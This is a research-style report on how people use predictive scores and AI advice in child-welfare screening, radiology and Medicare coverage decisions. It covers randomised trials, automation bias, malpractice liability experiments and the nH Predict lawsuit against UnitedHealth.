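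Oddly, a score can improve decisions without people following it, even though teams could already look up nearly everything that went into it. Grimon and Mills found that teams with the score more often wrote about siblings, custody and whether a problem was new. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, including those with uncertainty recorded in the teams' notes. A quick summary of the family's past may have left teams more time to think about the present complaint. But Grimon and Mills can't rule out that seeing any number would have reminded teams to consider the family's history.

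### Black children and the algorithm-only comparison

Without the score, teams investigated Black children about 20 percentage points more often than other children. The gap was especially wide among children with low scores. When teams could see the scores, they investigated low-scoring Black children at about the same rate as other low-scoring children.

This result is encouraging, but the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23. Among all Black children, investigations fell by an estimated 13 percentage points, with a wide margin of error.

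The results on children's health are also weak when broken down by group. The estimates suggest that the score reduced the gaps in later harm by at least half for Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children, but none of these reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills have since traced to an error in how they used their statistical software.

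They also wanted to know whether the score would have done better without the social workers. They could not test this directly because of the legal rules on what an agency must investigate. Instead, they took the children in the control group and simulated a rule that investigated the 30% with the highest scores:

- Where the rule and the team agreed, they used what actually happened to the child.
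- Where only the team had investigated, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit. This favours the rule.
- Where only the rule would have investigated, they tried a range of values for how much a visit might have helped.

Even with the favourable assumption, teams with access to the score did only slightly better than the rule for realistic values, and the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that the combination of team and score "would outperform algorithmic automation". There is clearer evidence that the rule would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than the teams did on their own.

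A softer policy would make investigation compulsory only for the very highest scores. Without the tool, some of the children teams screened out with a score of 20 went on to suffer a lot of harm. When teams had the tool, the children they screened out at that score did only slightly worse than average. A compulsory rule would therefore have added little in this county, because teams using the tool were already finding most of the high-scoring children at risk of serious harm.

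### Northampton County and the role of the team

In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) report a second randomised trial of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual records. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. There were fewer later reports of maltreatment and no evidence that racial disparities grew.

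Decisions moved towards the score in Northampton but not in Colorado, perhaps partly because the two groups were doing different jobs. The Colorado teams were deciding how to assess a new call, and the score contained no information about that call. Northampton's supervisors were deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny, and a high score is more directly relevant to that decision.

The Colorado results are easier to interpret because they come from hospitals. In Northampton, placing more high-scoring children in foster care would make the score look more accurate even if some placements were unnecessary, because such scores predict placement. The fall in later reports there could mean that children were safer, but it could also be partly because a child in foster care is no longer at home for a neighbour or teacher to worry about. Grimon and Mills found no significant change in later reports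 in Colorado even though injuries fell, and they regard the number of reports as a noisy measure of children's welfare.

Grimon and Mills think team discussion may have helped Colorado's workers use the score well. Teams heard the whole account of the call before looking at the score, and one person could not act on it without convincing the others. Larger teams had bigger improvements on some measures of fairness. However, the county didn't assign people to teams at random, and the trial had no workers deciding alone for comparison.

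Evidence from another county suggests that a team is not enough. Haim and Vaithianathan studied a large county in the western United States where teams discussed up to four reports in an hour. For technical reasons, the score was available in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They found that the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk families, had no clear effect on higher-risk ones, and made less difference over time. Records from before the tool arrived didn't show which meetings were in the morning, so the comparison is much weaker than a randomised trial. Still, the fading effect resembles what happened in Kentucky.

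### When the score was wrong

Allegheny County's tool, introduced in August 2016, accidentally provided a test of whether workers would follow a bad score. The tool showed the call worker one number for the whole family, based on the child with the highest risk. If any child scored 18 or more for the risk of removal, it also displayed a flag, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to screen out the report.

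The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the program was calculating some scores as if parts of a family's history did not exist. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova compared the scores that workers saw with recalculated ones for 10,946 reports. The displayed score was too low in 53% of cases and too high in 24%, though most errors were small. Some differences arose because information about a family had changed since the call, not because of the glitch.

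Workers paid attention to the tool but didn't follow it blindly. After it arrived, they screened in 77% of the reports that deserved a flag, up from 65%, and the rate for other reports fell from 61% to 49%. When a report's displayed score was too low, they screened it in more often than reports with the same recalculated score and no error. More than two-thirds of the reports that should have had a flag lacked one, and workers investigated these about as often as those that had one.

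Workers may not have spotted the errors, because the glitch did not affect families at random. The families whose scores were too low may have been in more danger in ways that were obvious from the call, and workers may have been responding to what they heard. Fogliato and colleagues found that investigations of these families led to services more often, which fits that explanation. Workers could also open the original records, where the family's history was still correct. Many of them had learned the job before the tool existed, so newer staff might not do as well.

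Workers showed a hint of automation bias with the 41 reports that the program wrongly flagged, which they screened in more often than similar reports without a flag. The number is too small to be sure, but we would expect this result if workers were reluctant to ask a supervisor for permission to override the tool, much like the judge in McLaughlin and Spiess's model who is penalized for going against advice.

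### Objections from families and researchers

One objection is that these tools penalise families for being poor or disabled. The Associated Press obtained the inputs to several tools and found that they included race, poverty, disability and family size, either directly or through stand-ins. Allegheny's first model used welfare and behavioural health records, and a family that pays for private treatment has fewer of these than one that relies on public services. The Associated Press also reported that the US Justice Department was investigating whether one Pennsylvania county's algorithm discriminated against disabled people.

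Defenders of the tools reply that workers could already see most of these records and have biases of their own, so the tools should be compared with what staff would do without a score. Allegheny County made a version of this argument when it introduced its tool. The county Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* cites an analysis showing that staff had been screening out 27% of the highest-risk cases and screening in 48% of the lowest-risk ones. These figures are weaker evidence against staff if the risk levels came from a model like the one the county wanted to introduce, because any disagreement with the model would then count as a staff mistake.

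The evidence on race in Allegheny is more useful but mixed. Fogliato and colleagues found that workers screened in reports involving Black children 9 percentage points more often than other reports, before and after the county adopted the tool. Following the score alone would have widened the gap to 15 points. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) found that the tool narrowed the gaps between Black and white children in both screening and removals. Two of the three helped build the tool. Neither study found that the tool made the gaps worse, which was the critics' main fear.

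Some states have withdrawn their screening tools rather than take the risk. Oregon stopped using its algorithm in 2022, after concerns that it could disproportionately affect Black families. *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* (Ho and Burke, 2022) reported that Illinois had already dropped a tool by then. Withdrawing a tool returns decisions to staff who may already be treating families unequally, so it does not make those decisions fair. But the Colorado trial could hardly have resolved Oregon's concerns, because it had ended only in March 2022 and included very few Black children.

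Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the development of the Colorado tool, also supported the trial there and co-wrote the study of morning and afternoon meetings. Random assignment and outside hospital records limit how much her involvement could have influenced the Colorado trial, but the other studies of these tools don't all have those protections.

### Who approves a decision and who answers for it

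The three counties with the clearest procedures put the burden of justification in different places.

| County | Who sees the score | What needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado trial county | The whole team | Every decision needs the team's unanimous agreement, whatever the score |
| Allegheny (2016–17) | The call worker | Screening out a flagged report needs a supervisor's approval |
| Northampton | The supervisor | Every decision to screen out needs a supervisor's approval |

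Only Allegheny required workers to get extra approval for departing from the tool, and they did not need it to screen in a family with a low score. Even with this requirement, staff followed the tool's flag only 61% of the time between December 2016 and November 2018, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). Since then, the county has had default rules for both high- and low-risk reports, and supervisors can override them.

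Northampton's procedure gives supervisors a more obvious defense. LehighValleyNews.com described the procedure during a trial run, in *New AI tool helps Northampton Co. determine which child abuse reports to investigate*, so it may not match the one in the published trial. If a front-line worker decides to screen out a report, the supervisor enters it into the program. If the score is between 1 and 8, the supervisor can drop the matter without reading the file. If the child is later harmed, the supervisor can point out that the rules did not require anyone to read it. A glitch like Allegheny's, which mostly made scores too low, would be especially dangerous here because a low score allows a report to be dropped without a second person reading the file.

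It is much less clear who answers for the outcome. Erin Dalton, who directs Allegheny County's human services department, told WITF (2021) that the county reviews serious cases "with a fine-tooth comb" and often finds an earlier call that staff had screened out. Such a review makes the agency examine its own decision, but it doesn't establish whether the call worker, the supervisor, the county or the tool's developers would be legally liable.

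In Allegheny, neither families nor their lawyers are allowed to know the scores, according to the Associated Press. Parents therefore can't correct mistakes in them. The developers say that they make their models public, but parents can't learn from a description of a model what score a worker saw or whether the worker followed it.

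## Radiologists, missed findings and malpractice juries

The studies of bail and child protection show how people use software to make decisions, but not whom others blame afterwards. Blame can be studied in medicine, because an injured patient can sue the doctor, and a jury may have to decide whether the doctor was at fault. The most useful experiments concern radiologists, who interpret X-rays and other scans. They use AI heavily, and an abnormality they miss can kill the patient.

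### Before, beside or after the radiologist

A hospital can run the software before a radiologist looks at a scan, to move urgent cases up the queue or determine how many people read each scan. It can display the software's marks beside the image during the reading. Or it can hold the results back until the radiologist has formed an opinion, and use them as a second check.

A mistake is easier to trace if the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the software's marks, because the radiologist can then record an independent opinion. If the marks were on the screen from the start, nobody can tell later what the radiologist would have concluded alone. Software that sorts the queue can do harm before the radiologist is involved. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports experts' concern that such programs could misjudge how severe a case is without the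 attending doctor knowing.

AI support can also improve readings. A randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden compared the usual practice, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, with a system in which software scored each mammogram and most went to a single radiologist. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for the usual pairs, without increasing false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results showed that AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

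### What a wrong result does to a reading

An average improvement can hide cases in which the software was wrong and the radiologist followed it. Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and colleagues looked for this effect in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023). Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions and said whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They read the X-rays first without AI, then three times with results that the researchers had made up and presented as an AI's. Twelve of those results were deliberately wrong (eight false alarms and four misses).

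Without AI, the radiologists wrongly dismissed an abnormality 2.7% of the time. When the supposed AI had missed it, they did so between 20.7% and 33.0% of the time, depending on how the researchers presented the results. Needless requests for a follow-up scan rose from 51.4% to between 80.5% and 86.0%. The X-rays had not changed, so these increases are good evidence of automation bias. The study had only six readers and twelve doctored results, so it gives only a rough estimate of the size of the bias.

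Experience only partly protects radiologists from wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions presented as coming from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20% right and the most experienced about 45%.

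Doctors who use newer AI models can be misled too. An article republished by HEAL Security describes a randomised trial in *NEJM AI* in which a model's intentionally wrong output easily led doctors astray.

### Negligence and the standard of care

To win a malpractice case in the United States, a patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, that the doctor breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. A doctor breaches the duty by falling short of the *standard of care*, which is roughly what a reasonably competent doctor in the same specialty would have done in the same situation. Competent radiologists sometimes miss tumours, so a radiologist who misses one has not necessarily breached the duty.

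Doctors have had a large part in setting the standard of care. *Encroachment on the Medical Profession* (Shachar, Baruch and King, 2026) describes how, for much of US history, physicians controlled what counted as an appropriate medical choice and their societies published the guidelines. The profession hasn't settled what a competent doctor does with an AI's output, so a jury has little guidance.

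Doctors could face legal risk both for following AI and for not using it. Richard Anderson, who runs the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, warns in KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026) that a doctor takes a legal risk by following an AI recommendation that departs from the current standard of care. On that view, the AI's recommendation is a poor defence. The American Bazaar's *The malpractice question with AI is not what the doctor did* discusses the investor Reid Hoffman's suggestion that failing to consult AI could one day be malpractice. That is a forecast, not a statement of current law, but the standard of care changes with common practice. If nearly every competent radiologist used AI, a radiologist who didn't might have to explain why.

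Anderson said in June 2026 that he had seen almost no lawsuits related to AI. Because real cases provide little evidence so far, researchers have written hypothetical ones.

### A lawsuit with five versions

In 2025, Bernstein and colleagues published an experiment in *NEJM AI* with 1,334 US adults as mock jurors. Cheng and Shroff (2025) summarise the design in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. Participants read about a radiologist facing a lawsuit from the patient or family for missing an abnormality. In one case, the abnormality was a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, it was lung cancer and the patient died.

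The researchers then randomly varied what the participants learned about AI:

- The story did not mention AI.
- The AI had found nothing either.
- The AI had found nothing either, and participants learned that 1% of its all-clears are wrong.
- The AI had flagged the abnormality.
- The AI had flagged the abnormality, and participants learned that 50% of its flags are wrong.

Everyone answered one question, whether the radiologist had met their duty of care to the patient. The researchers counted a "no" as siding with the plaintiff, the person suing.

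| What participants read | Sided with plaintiff: brain bleed | Sided with plaintiff: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 64–65% |
| AI found nothing | 50.0% | 64–65% |
| AI found nothing, 1% of all-clears wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

In the remaining version, participants also knew that half of the AI's flags were wrong, and they sided with the plaintiff less often than when they knew only that the AI had flagged the abnormality.

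Following the software therefore gave the radiologist cover, as this report uses the term. A radiologist who had agreed with a mistaken AI fared much better than one who had rejected a correct AI, with a gap of 23 percentage points for the brain bleed.

Radiologists who had agreed with a mistaken all-clear did not fare significantly better than radiologists who had no AI. Unless participants also heard the error rate, the software did little to protect a radiologist who followed it and considerably hurt one who rejected a correct flag. These results fit McLaughlin and Spiess's penalty for going against advice better than they fit Albright's model, in which following advice provides cover.

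Bernstein suggests that people blame the radiologist more because they think of AI as magic and assume it is always right. That may be part of the reason, but a flag also gives the radiologist a better chance of finding the bleed, so it seems reasonable to expect more of a radiologist who was warned. To separate the two explanations, the experiment would have needed a version in which a human colleague pointed out the bleed and the radiologist dismissed it.

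### Two kinds of error rate

The percentages that participants heard have technical names. The *false discovery rate* is the share of an AI's flags that are wrong. The *false omission rate* is the share of its all-clears that are wrong. Here is an invented hospital with 10,000 brain scans, where the AI has the same two rates as in the experiment:

| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the scan | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
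| AI gives the all-clear | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |

The false discovery rate is 500 ÷ 1,000, or 50%. The false omission rate is 90 ÷ 9,000, or 1%.

This AI is fairly good, even though its false discovery rate is 50%. It finds 500 of the 590 bleeds, about 85%, and wrongly flags only about 5% of the healthy scans. Half of its flags are wrong because healthy scans are so much more common. If bleeds were ten times rarer and the AI were just as good at telling the two kinds of scan apart, about 91% of its flags would be wrong. A false discovery rate from one hospital could therefore mislead a jury about another.

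Radiologists benefit when participants hear the AI's false discovery rate. Participants who know only that the AI found the bleed may conclude that the radiologist ignored the answer. If they also know that half the flags are wrong, they can see that radiologists have to reject many of them. Bernstein says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* that people have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts an AI once they know that it isn't perfect.

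That explanation doesn't fit the false omission rate as well. Telling people that only 1% of the AI's all-clears are wrong makes it sound extremely reliable, yet support for the plaintiff in the brain-bleed case fell from 50.0% to 34.0%. Participants may have thought it reasonable to agree with such a reliable program, or concluded that a bleed it had missed must have been very hard to see. Here the software does seem to have protected the radiologist, since 56.3% sided with the plaintiff when there was no AI.

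The participants may have been too lenient about the 50% figure. Suppose a missed bleed is 19 times as harmful as an unnecessary extra test. By the threshold formula for bail in the opening section, the radiologist should order the test whenever the chance of a bleed is above 1 ÷ (1 + 19), or 5%. A flag that is right half the time puts the chance at 50% before the radiologist looks, and the radiologist's own reading would have to lower it to 5% or less to justify skipping the test. A good lawyer for the patient would tell the jury that half of these flags are correct.

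### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein's group then asked whether a radiologist could reduce the blame by working differently. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received t-PA, a drug that breaks up clots and is dangerous for someone who is bleeding. The patient suffered irreversible brain damage.

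Half of the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and 106 of these 142 (74.7%) found a breach of duty. The others read that the radiologist had interpreted the scan first without the AI and then with it, and 74 of these 140 (52.9%) found a breach. The difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.0002).

The second figure is close to the 56.3% who blamed a radiologist working without AI in the earlier experiment, so reading the scan twice may remove most of the extra blame for rejecting a correct flag. It isn't clear whether this is because the radiologist looked twice, which suggests care, or because they formed an opinion before the software could influence it. The researchers acknowledge that the early opinion alone may be enough.

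In the story, the second reading didn't help the patient, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times. In a real hospital, an independent first reading might reduce automation bias, but a study of mock jurors can't show whether it does. Reading every scan twice would also take time, so a hospital that bought AI hoping for a saving like Sweden's would lose some of that saving.

### From invented cases to verdicts

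The 72.9% figure does not predict how often patients would win. Participants read a short description and answered one question alone, whereas a real jury hears expert witnesses from both sides, receives instructions on the law and deliberates before voting. The question also covered only the breach of duty, so some who answered "no" might still have decided that the mistake did not cause the injury.

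The differences between the versions are more credible than the percentages, because the researchers assigned the versions at random and the stories differed only in the details about AI. The two experiments also produced nearly the same figure for a radiologist who rejected a correct flag on a brain scan, 72.9% and 74.7%, although the same team ran both. In a real trial, the AI's flag might matter less because it would be one exhibit among many, or it might matter more if the patient's lawyer put the scan on a large screen with the AI's mark over the bleed.

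Verdicts may never show whether jurors punish radiologists for rejecting a correct AI flag. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* points out that most malpractice cases end in private settlements, and that those that reach court take years. But lawyers settle partly based on what they expect a jury to do. If they believe jurors punish radiologists for rejecting a correct flag, the patients in those cases can demand more money, whether or not the belief is right.

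### Ordering tests for protection

Radiologists who share that belief have a reason to order a further test whenever the AI flags something, even if they see nothing wrong. Ordering tests or treatment mainly to avoid being sued is called *defensive medicine*. Grayson Baird, who worked on both jury experiments, told Penn State that radiologists risk too much by disagreeing with AI, and that patients face anxiety, discomfort and further tests as a result.

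Suppose the radiologist in the 5% example also faces a personal penalty, 30 times the harm of a needless test, for missing something the AI had flagged. The threshold falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 19 + 30), or 2%. A radiologist who puts the risk at 3% after studying the scan would order a test they don't think is worth it for the patient, and 97 out of 100 such patients would be tested needlessly.

An all-clear from the AI puts less pressure on a radiologist to agree than a flagged abnormality does. A radiologist who still suspects something takes little legal risk by ordering a test. In the main experiment, an all-clear also gave the radiologist little legal protection unless participants were told how rarely the AI's all-clears were wrong.

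In Bernstein's 2023 study with the made-up AI results, the researchers sometimes told the radiologists that the AI's results would stay on file, and sometimes that they would be deleted. On the false alarms, the radiologists asked for a needless follow-up scan 86.0% of the time when they thought the results would stay, and 80.5% when they thought they would be deleted. Fear of a lawsuit is a natural explanation, because a deleted flag can't appear in court, but the effect is modest and comes from only six radiologists.

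Extra tests can be worthwhile. Three of the 100 patients in the example have a real abnormality, and a society that cared more about those three could reasonably choose a lower threshold for testing. The pressure to follow the AI might also help if radiologists are bad at judging when to reject it, as most of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues were. But a penalty that depends on the AI's flag rather than the patient's risk is a crude way to achieve these benefits.

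Doctors can also protect themselves by writing down why they overrode the AI, which takes less time than a second reading and costs the patient nothing. MDLinx's *AI and malpractice risk* lists questions that may come up in a lawsuit, including whether the doctor considered the AI's output, why they overrode it, and whether they documented their own reasoning. But having to give a reason could discourage good overrides as well as careless ones, as may have happened with Kentucky's judges.

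### Who else could be liable

The mock jurors judged only the radiologist, not the hospital that bought the software or the company that made it, so the experiments can't show whether the radiologist was a moral crumple zone. Johns Hopkins researchers addressed that question more directly in a 2025 *JAMA Health Forum* article, cited in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026). They noted that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators, and argued that because people think the human operator controls the technology, "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator".

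Whether the shift is undue depends on the case. If the AI flagged the bleed and the radiologist dismissed it, the product worked, and it is hard to see what blame the vendor has escaped. The complaint makes more sense when the AI also missed the bleed, or when the hospital gave the radiologist too little time to check.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, wants the law to divide liability more widely. In October 2026 it published a framework that splits responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). The AMA argues that much of how clinical AI is built and deployed is outside doctors' control, so nobody should expect them to stand between the software and harm to patients, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical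 AI* reports (Vaidya, 2026). The AMA believes liability should generally fall on whoever is best placed to know about a risk and prevent it.

The framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, under which one party agrees to cover another's losses. Suppose a court awards a patient $2 million and finds the hospital 75% responsible and the vendor 25%. The vendor owes $500,000, but if the hospital has agreed to indemnify it, the hospital may end up paying that as well. *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026), an opinion piece on KevinMD, instead calls for vendors to offer clinicians real indemnification and state clearly what their products can do.

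In November 2026, the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. The AMA says that hospitals, insurers and other organisations that require a particular product should be responsible for harmful errors, along with technology vendors. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. The AMA has held parts of this position for some time. Nashville Medical News' *AMA advances new principles to put AI into practice* quotes an earlier policy that whoever makes the use of AI compulsory "must be assigned all applicable liability".

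The case for shielding doctors from liability is strongest when they can't check the software. The AMA gives the example of a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, when the physician may be unable to verify the inputs. A radiologist is usually better placed to check the software, because they can examine the scan themselves.

The proposal would probably not help the radiologist whom the mock jurors blamed most. The AI was right and the radiologist's own judgement caused the harm, so there was no faulty product to blame. It would be more useful to a radiologist who had agreed with a mistaken all-clear. The proposal could therefore make following the AI legally safer without reducing the risk of overriding it, which would add to the pressure that Baird describes. The AMA's demand for performance data could do more for radiologists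 who use their own judgement, since participants blamed them less after hearing the AI's error rate.

### Hospitals and developers

Hospitals agree with doctors that developers and vendors should take on more of the burden. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, because hospitals can't easily find flaws in a program whose workings they can't see. But hospitals are also the most likely to require their doctors to use a product, and the AMA wants hospitals that do so to answer for the product's errors.

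For now, health care providers are liable in most states when something goes wrong with an AI tool, according to Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), he describes a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them. Hospitals are particularly worried that agents will act outside the hospitals' protected systems and expose patients' records.

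Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama that involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer avoided liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Human review meant to protect patients can therefore protect the developer, even if the doctor has little means of checking the result. Future cases may be decided differently. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does.

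AdvaMed, the trade group for medical device makers, wants the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI. It opposes monitoring products after they go on sale if the burden isn't based on their actual risk. That could conflict with hospitals' wish for vendors to watch for flaws. The FDA also regulates only software that counts as a medical device, which excludes some of the AI that doctors use.

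At least one company, Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has accepted some of the risk by buying malpractice insurance. Brian Anderson thinks more technology companies may accept shared liability, especially for software that acts with some independence. A company has a harder time saying that the doctor made the decision when its software did most of the work.

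## Insurance coverage and the nH Predict lawsuit

In a lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, former patients and their families say that a program called nH Predict determined when the company stopped paying for their care. UnitedHealth says that its doctors made those decisions. The two sides therefore disagree about whether the human reviewer decided anything, which is not in dispute when a judge sets bail after hearing a risk level or a radiologist signs a report after seeing a flag.

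The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. About 31 million people had such a plan in 2023, just over half of those eligible, according to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024). Many older patients leave hospital too weak to go home and move to a skilled nursing facility. Medicare covers the stay only while the patient needs daily skilled nursing or therapy that, in practice, only such a facility can provide. Someone therefore has to keep reassessing that need.

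### From a forecast to a denial

nH Predict forecasts how long a patient will stay in the facility. It also estimates how much the patient's physical abilities will improve, how much help they will need after leaving, and how likely they are to return to hospital. According to the complaint, it compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients. The forecast is a prediction and not a recommendation. If similar patients stayed for 17 days, it doesn't follow that this one will be ready to leave on day 17, or that all the others were.

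The tool comes from naviHealth, a company that began managing this care for UnitedHealth in July 2019 and that UnitedHealth bought in 2020. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes how staff use the forecast during a stay:

1. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses it to help choose a date for reviewing whether the patient still needs the facility.
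2. By that date, the coordinator collects the facility's records and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director. Coordinators can't deny coverage.
3. The medical director, who is a licensed doctor, reviews the patient's clinical information and decides whether coverage continues.

naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors.

If the director decides against the patient, the patient receives a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage and gets a detailed explanation only after appealing. The appeal goes to a Quality Improvement Organization, an independent body that can reinstate coverage. A patient who loses can ask the same body to reconsider, then go to an administrative law judge, and finally to the Medicare Appeals Council.

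Patients often have to decide whether to leave or risk owing for their care before they know the result of an appeal. According to the complaint, Glennette Kell had emergency surgery in August 2023 that left her unable to walk. Two weeks after she entered a nursing facility, UnitedHealth told her that coverage would end in two days. She won her appeal on 27 September, but a second denial had arrived the day before. After a third notice in October, the independent body sided with the insurer, and she paid about $10,000 for her care. A successful appeal protects a patient only until the next review, though repeated reviews aren't necessarily abusive, because a patient's need for skilled care can change from one month to the next.

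### The allegations

*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, filed in November 2023, is named for Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying in July 2022, after about two and a half weeks of physical therapy. His therapist's notes still recorded weakness and reduced movement. His appeals failed, and his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later.

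The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors, set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the forecast, and disciplined and fired employees who departed from the forecast. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the allegation about the target relies on reporting by the health news outlet STAT, which cited internal company documents. UnitedHealth denies these allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

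A 1% target makes more sense as an average across patients than as a limit for each one, because 1% of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. If a coordinator had 50 patients, each with a forecast of 20 days, the total would be 1,000 days and the coordinator could exceed it by 10. One patient who needed ten extra days would use up the whole allowance. Coordinators could meet such a target honestly, for instance by arranging home care sooner, so the target wouldn't prove that anyone wrongly lost coverage. But it would give them a reason to resist every request for more time.

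### Why the reversal rate is not an error rate

The complaint's best-known claim is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The plaintiffs base this on an allegation, made "upon information and belief", that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. The phrase means that they believe the allegation but don't claim to know it first-hand. They also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, but that figure comes from a study of a different kind of insurance, the plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. At that rate, about two of every 1,000 denials would be appealed and the rest would go unchecked.

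There are better figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, reports that insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of these denials and won more than 80% of the appeals. These figures cover all insurers and all types of care, but they show the difficulty:

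| Denials in 2023 | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| All denials | 3,200,000 |
| Appealed | 384,000 |
| Overturned on appeal, at 80% | 307,000 |
| Never appealed | 2,816,000 |

The overturned denials are about 10% of all denials. If we count every successful appeal as an insurer's mistake and every failed one as a correct denial, the error rate could be anywhere from 10% to 98%, depending on how many of the unappealed denials were wrong.

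Patients with strong cases, or with a doctor willing to help, are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate. The sickest patients may be the least able to appeal, which would lower the reversal rate. The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth usually gives up or pays when a case reaches an administrative law judge, to keep anyone from completing the appeals process and earning the right to sue. If so, those reversals are weak evidence that the denials were medically wrong, which weakens the 90% figure. Several of the plaintiffs, including Lokken, lost their appeals, so their denials would count as correct by this measure.

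The true error rate for denials would not show how often the forecast was wrong. Comparing forecasts with actual stays wouldn't show this either, because patients tend to leave when the insurer stops paying, which makes a short forecast look accurate. Northampton's child-welfare score had a similar problem.

None of this makes the reversals reassuring. On Potter's figures, about 307,000 refusals in a single year did not survive a second look.

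### What a doctor's decision would prove

UnitedHealth responds that nH Predict helps people plan care. BenefitsPRO (2023) quoted a naviHealth spokesperson as saying the tool "is used as a guide" to what help a patient may need. In its memorandum, UnitedHealth Group says medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool. It has also agreed to produce documents showing that directors' pay doesn't depend on how many requests they deny.

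Even if all of this is true, the forecast can affect who loses coverage. Suppose two patients have the same needs, but the tool forecasts 14 days for one and 21 for the other. If coordinators schedule reviews around those forecasts, the first patient could lose coverage a week before anyone considers ending it for the second. The medical director might never see either forecast. Coordinators can choose another date, so any pressure on them to stay close to the forecast matters.

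UnitedHealth argued that coordinators' performance targets were irrelevant to the lawsuit because coordinators can't deny coverage. That is a reasonable point about who made the final decision, but coordinators determine which cases the directors see and when.

Cover also works differently here than it did for judges. UnitedHealth defends itself by pointing to its doctors, rather than the doctors defending their decisions by pointing to the software. The plaintiffs sued the companies and not the medical directors, so the directors are not a moral crumple zone in this case and don't face the malpractice juries that worry radiologists. But Kell alleges that after each denial, UnitedHealth refused to tell her which doctor had made the decision. If that is true, she could not ask that doctor for an explanation.

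### What the court has decided

Medicare patients normally have to complete every stage of appeal before they can sue. Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota waived this requirement in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). The plaintiffs had alleged that UnitedHealth made it almost impossible to reach the final stage, and that patients suffered harm that later payment couldn't undo. The judge had to assume at this point in the case that the allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish that they are.

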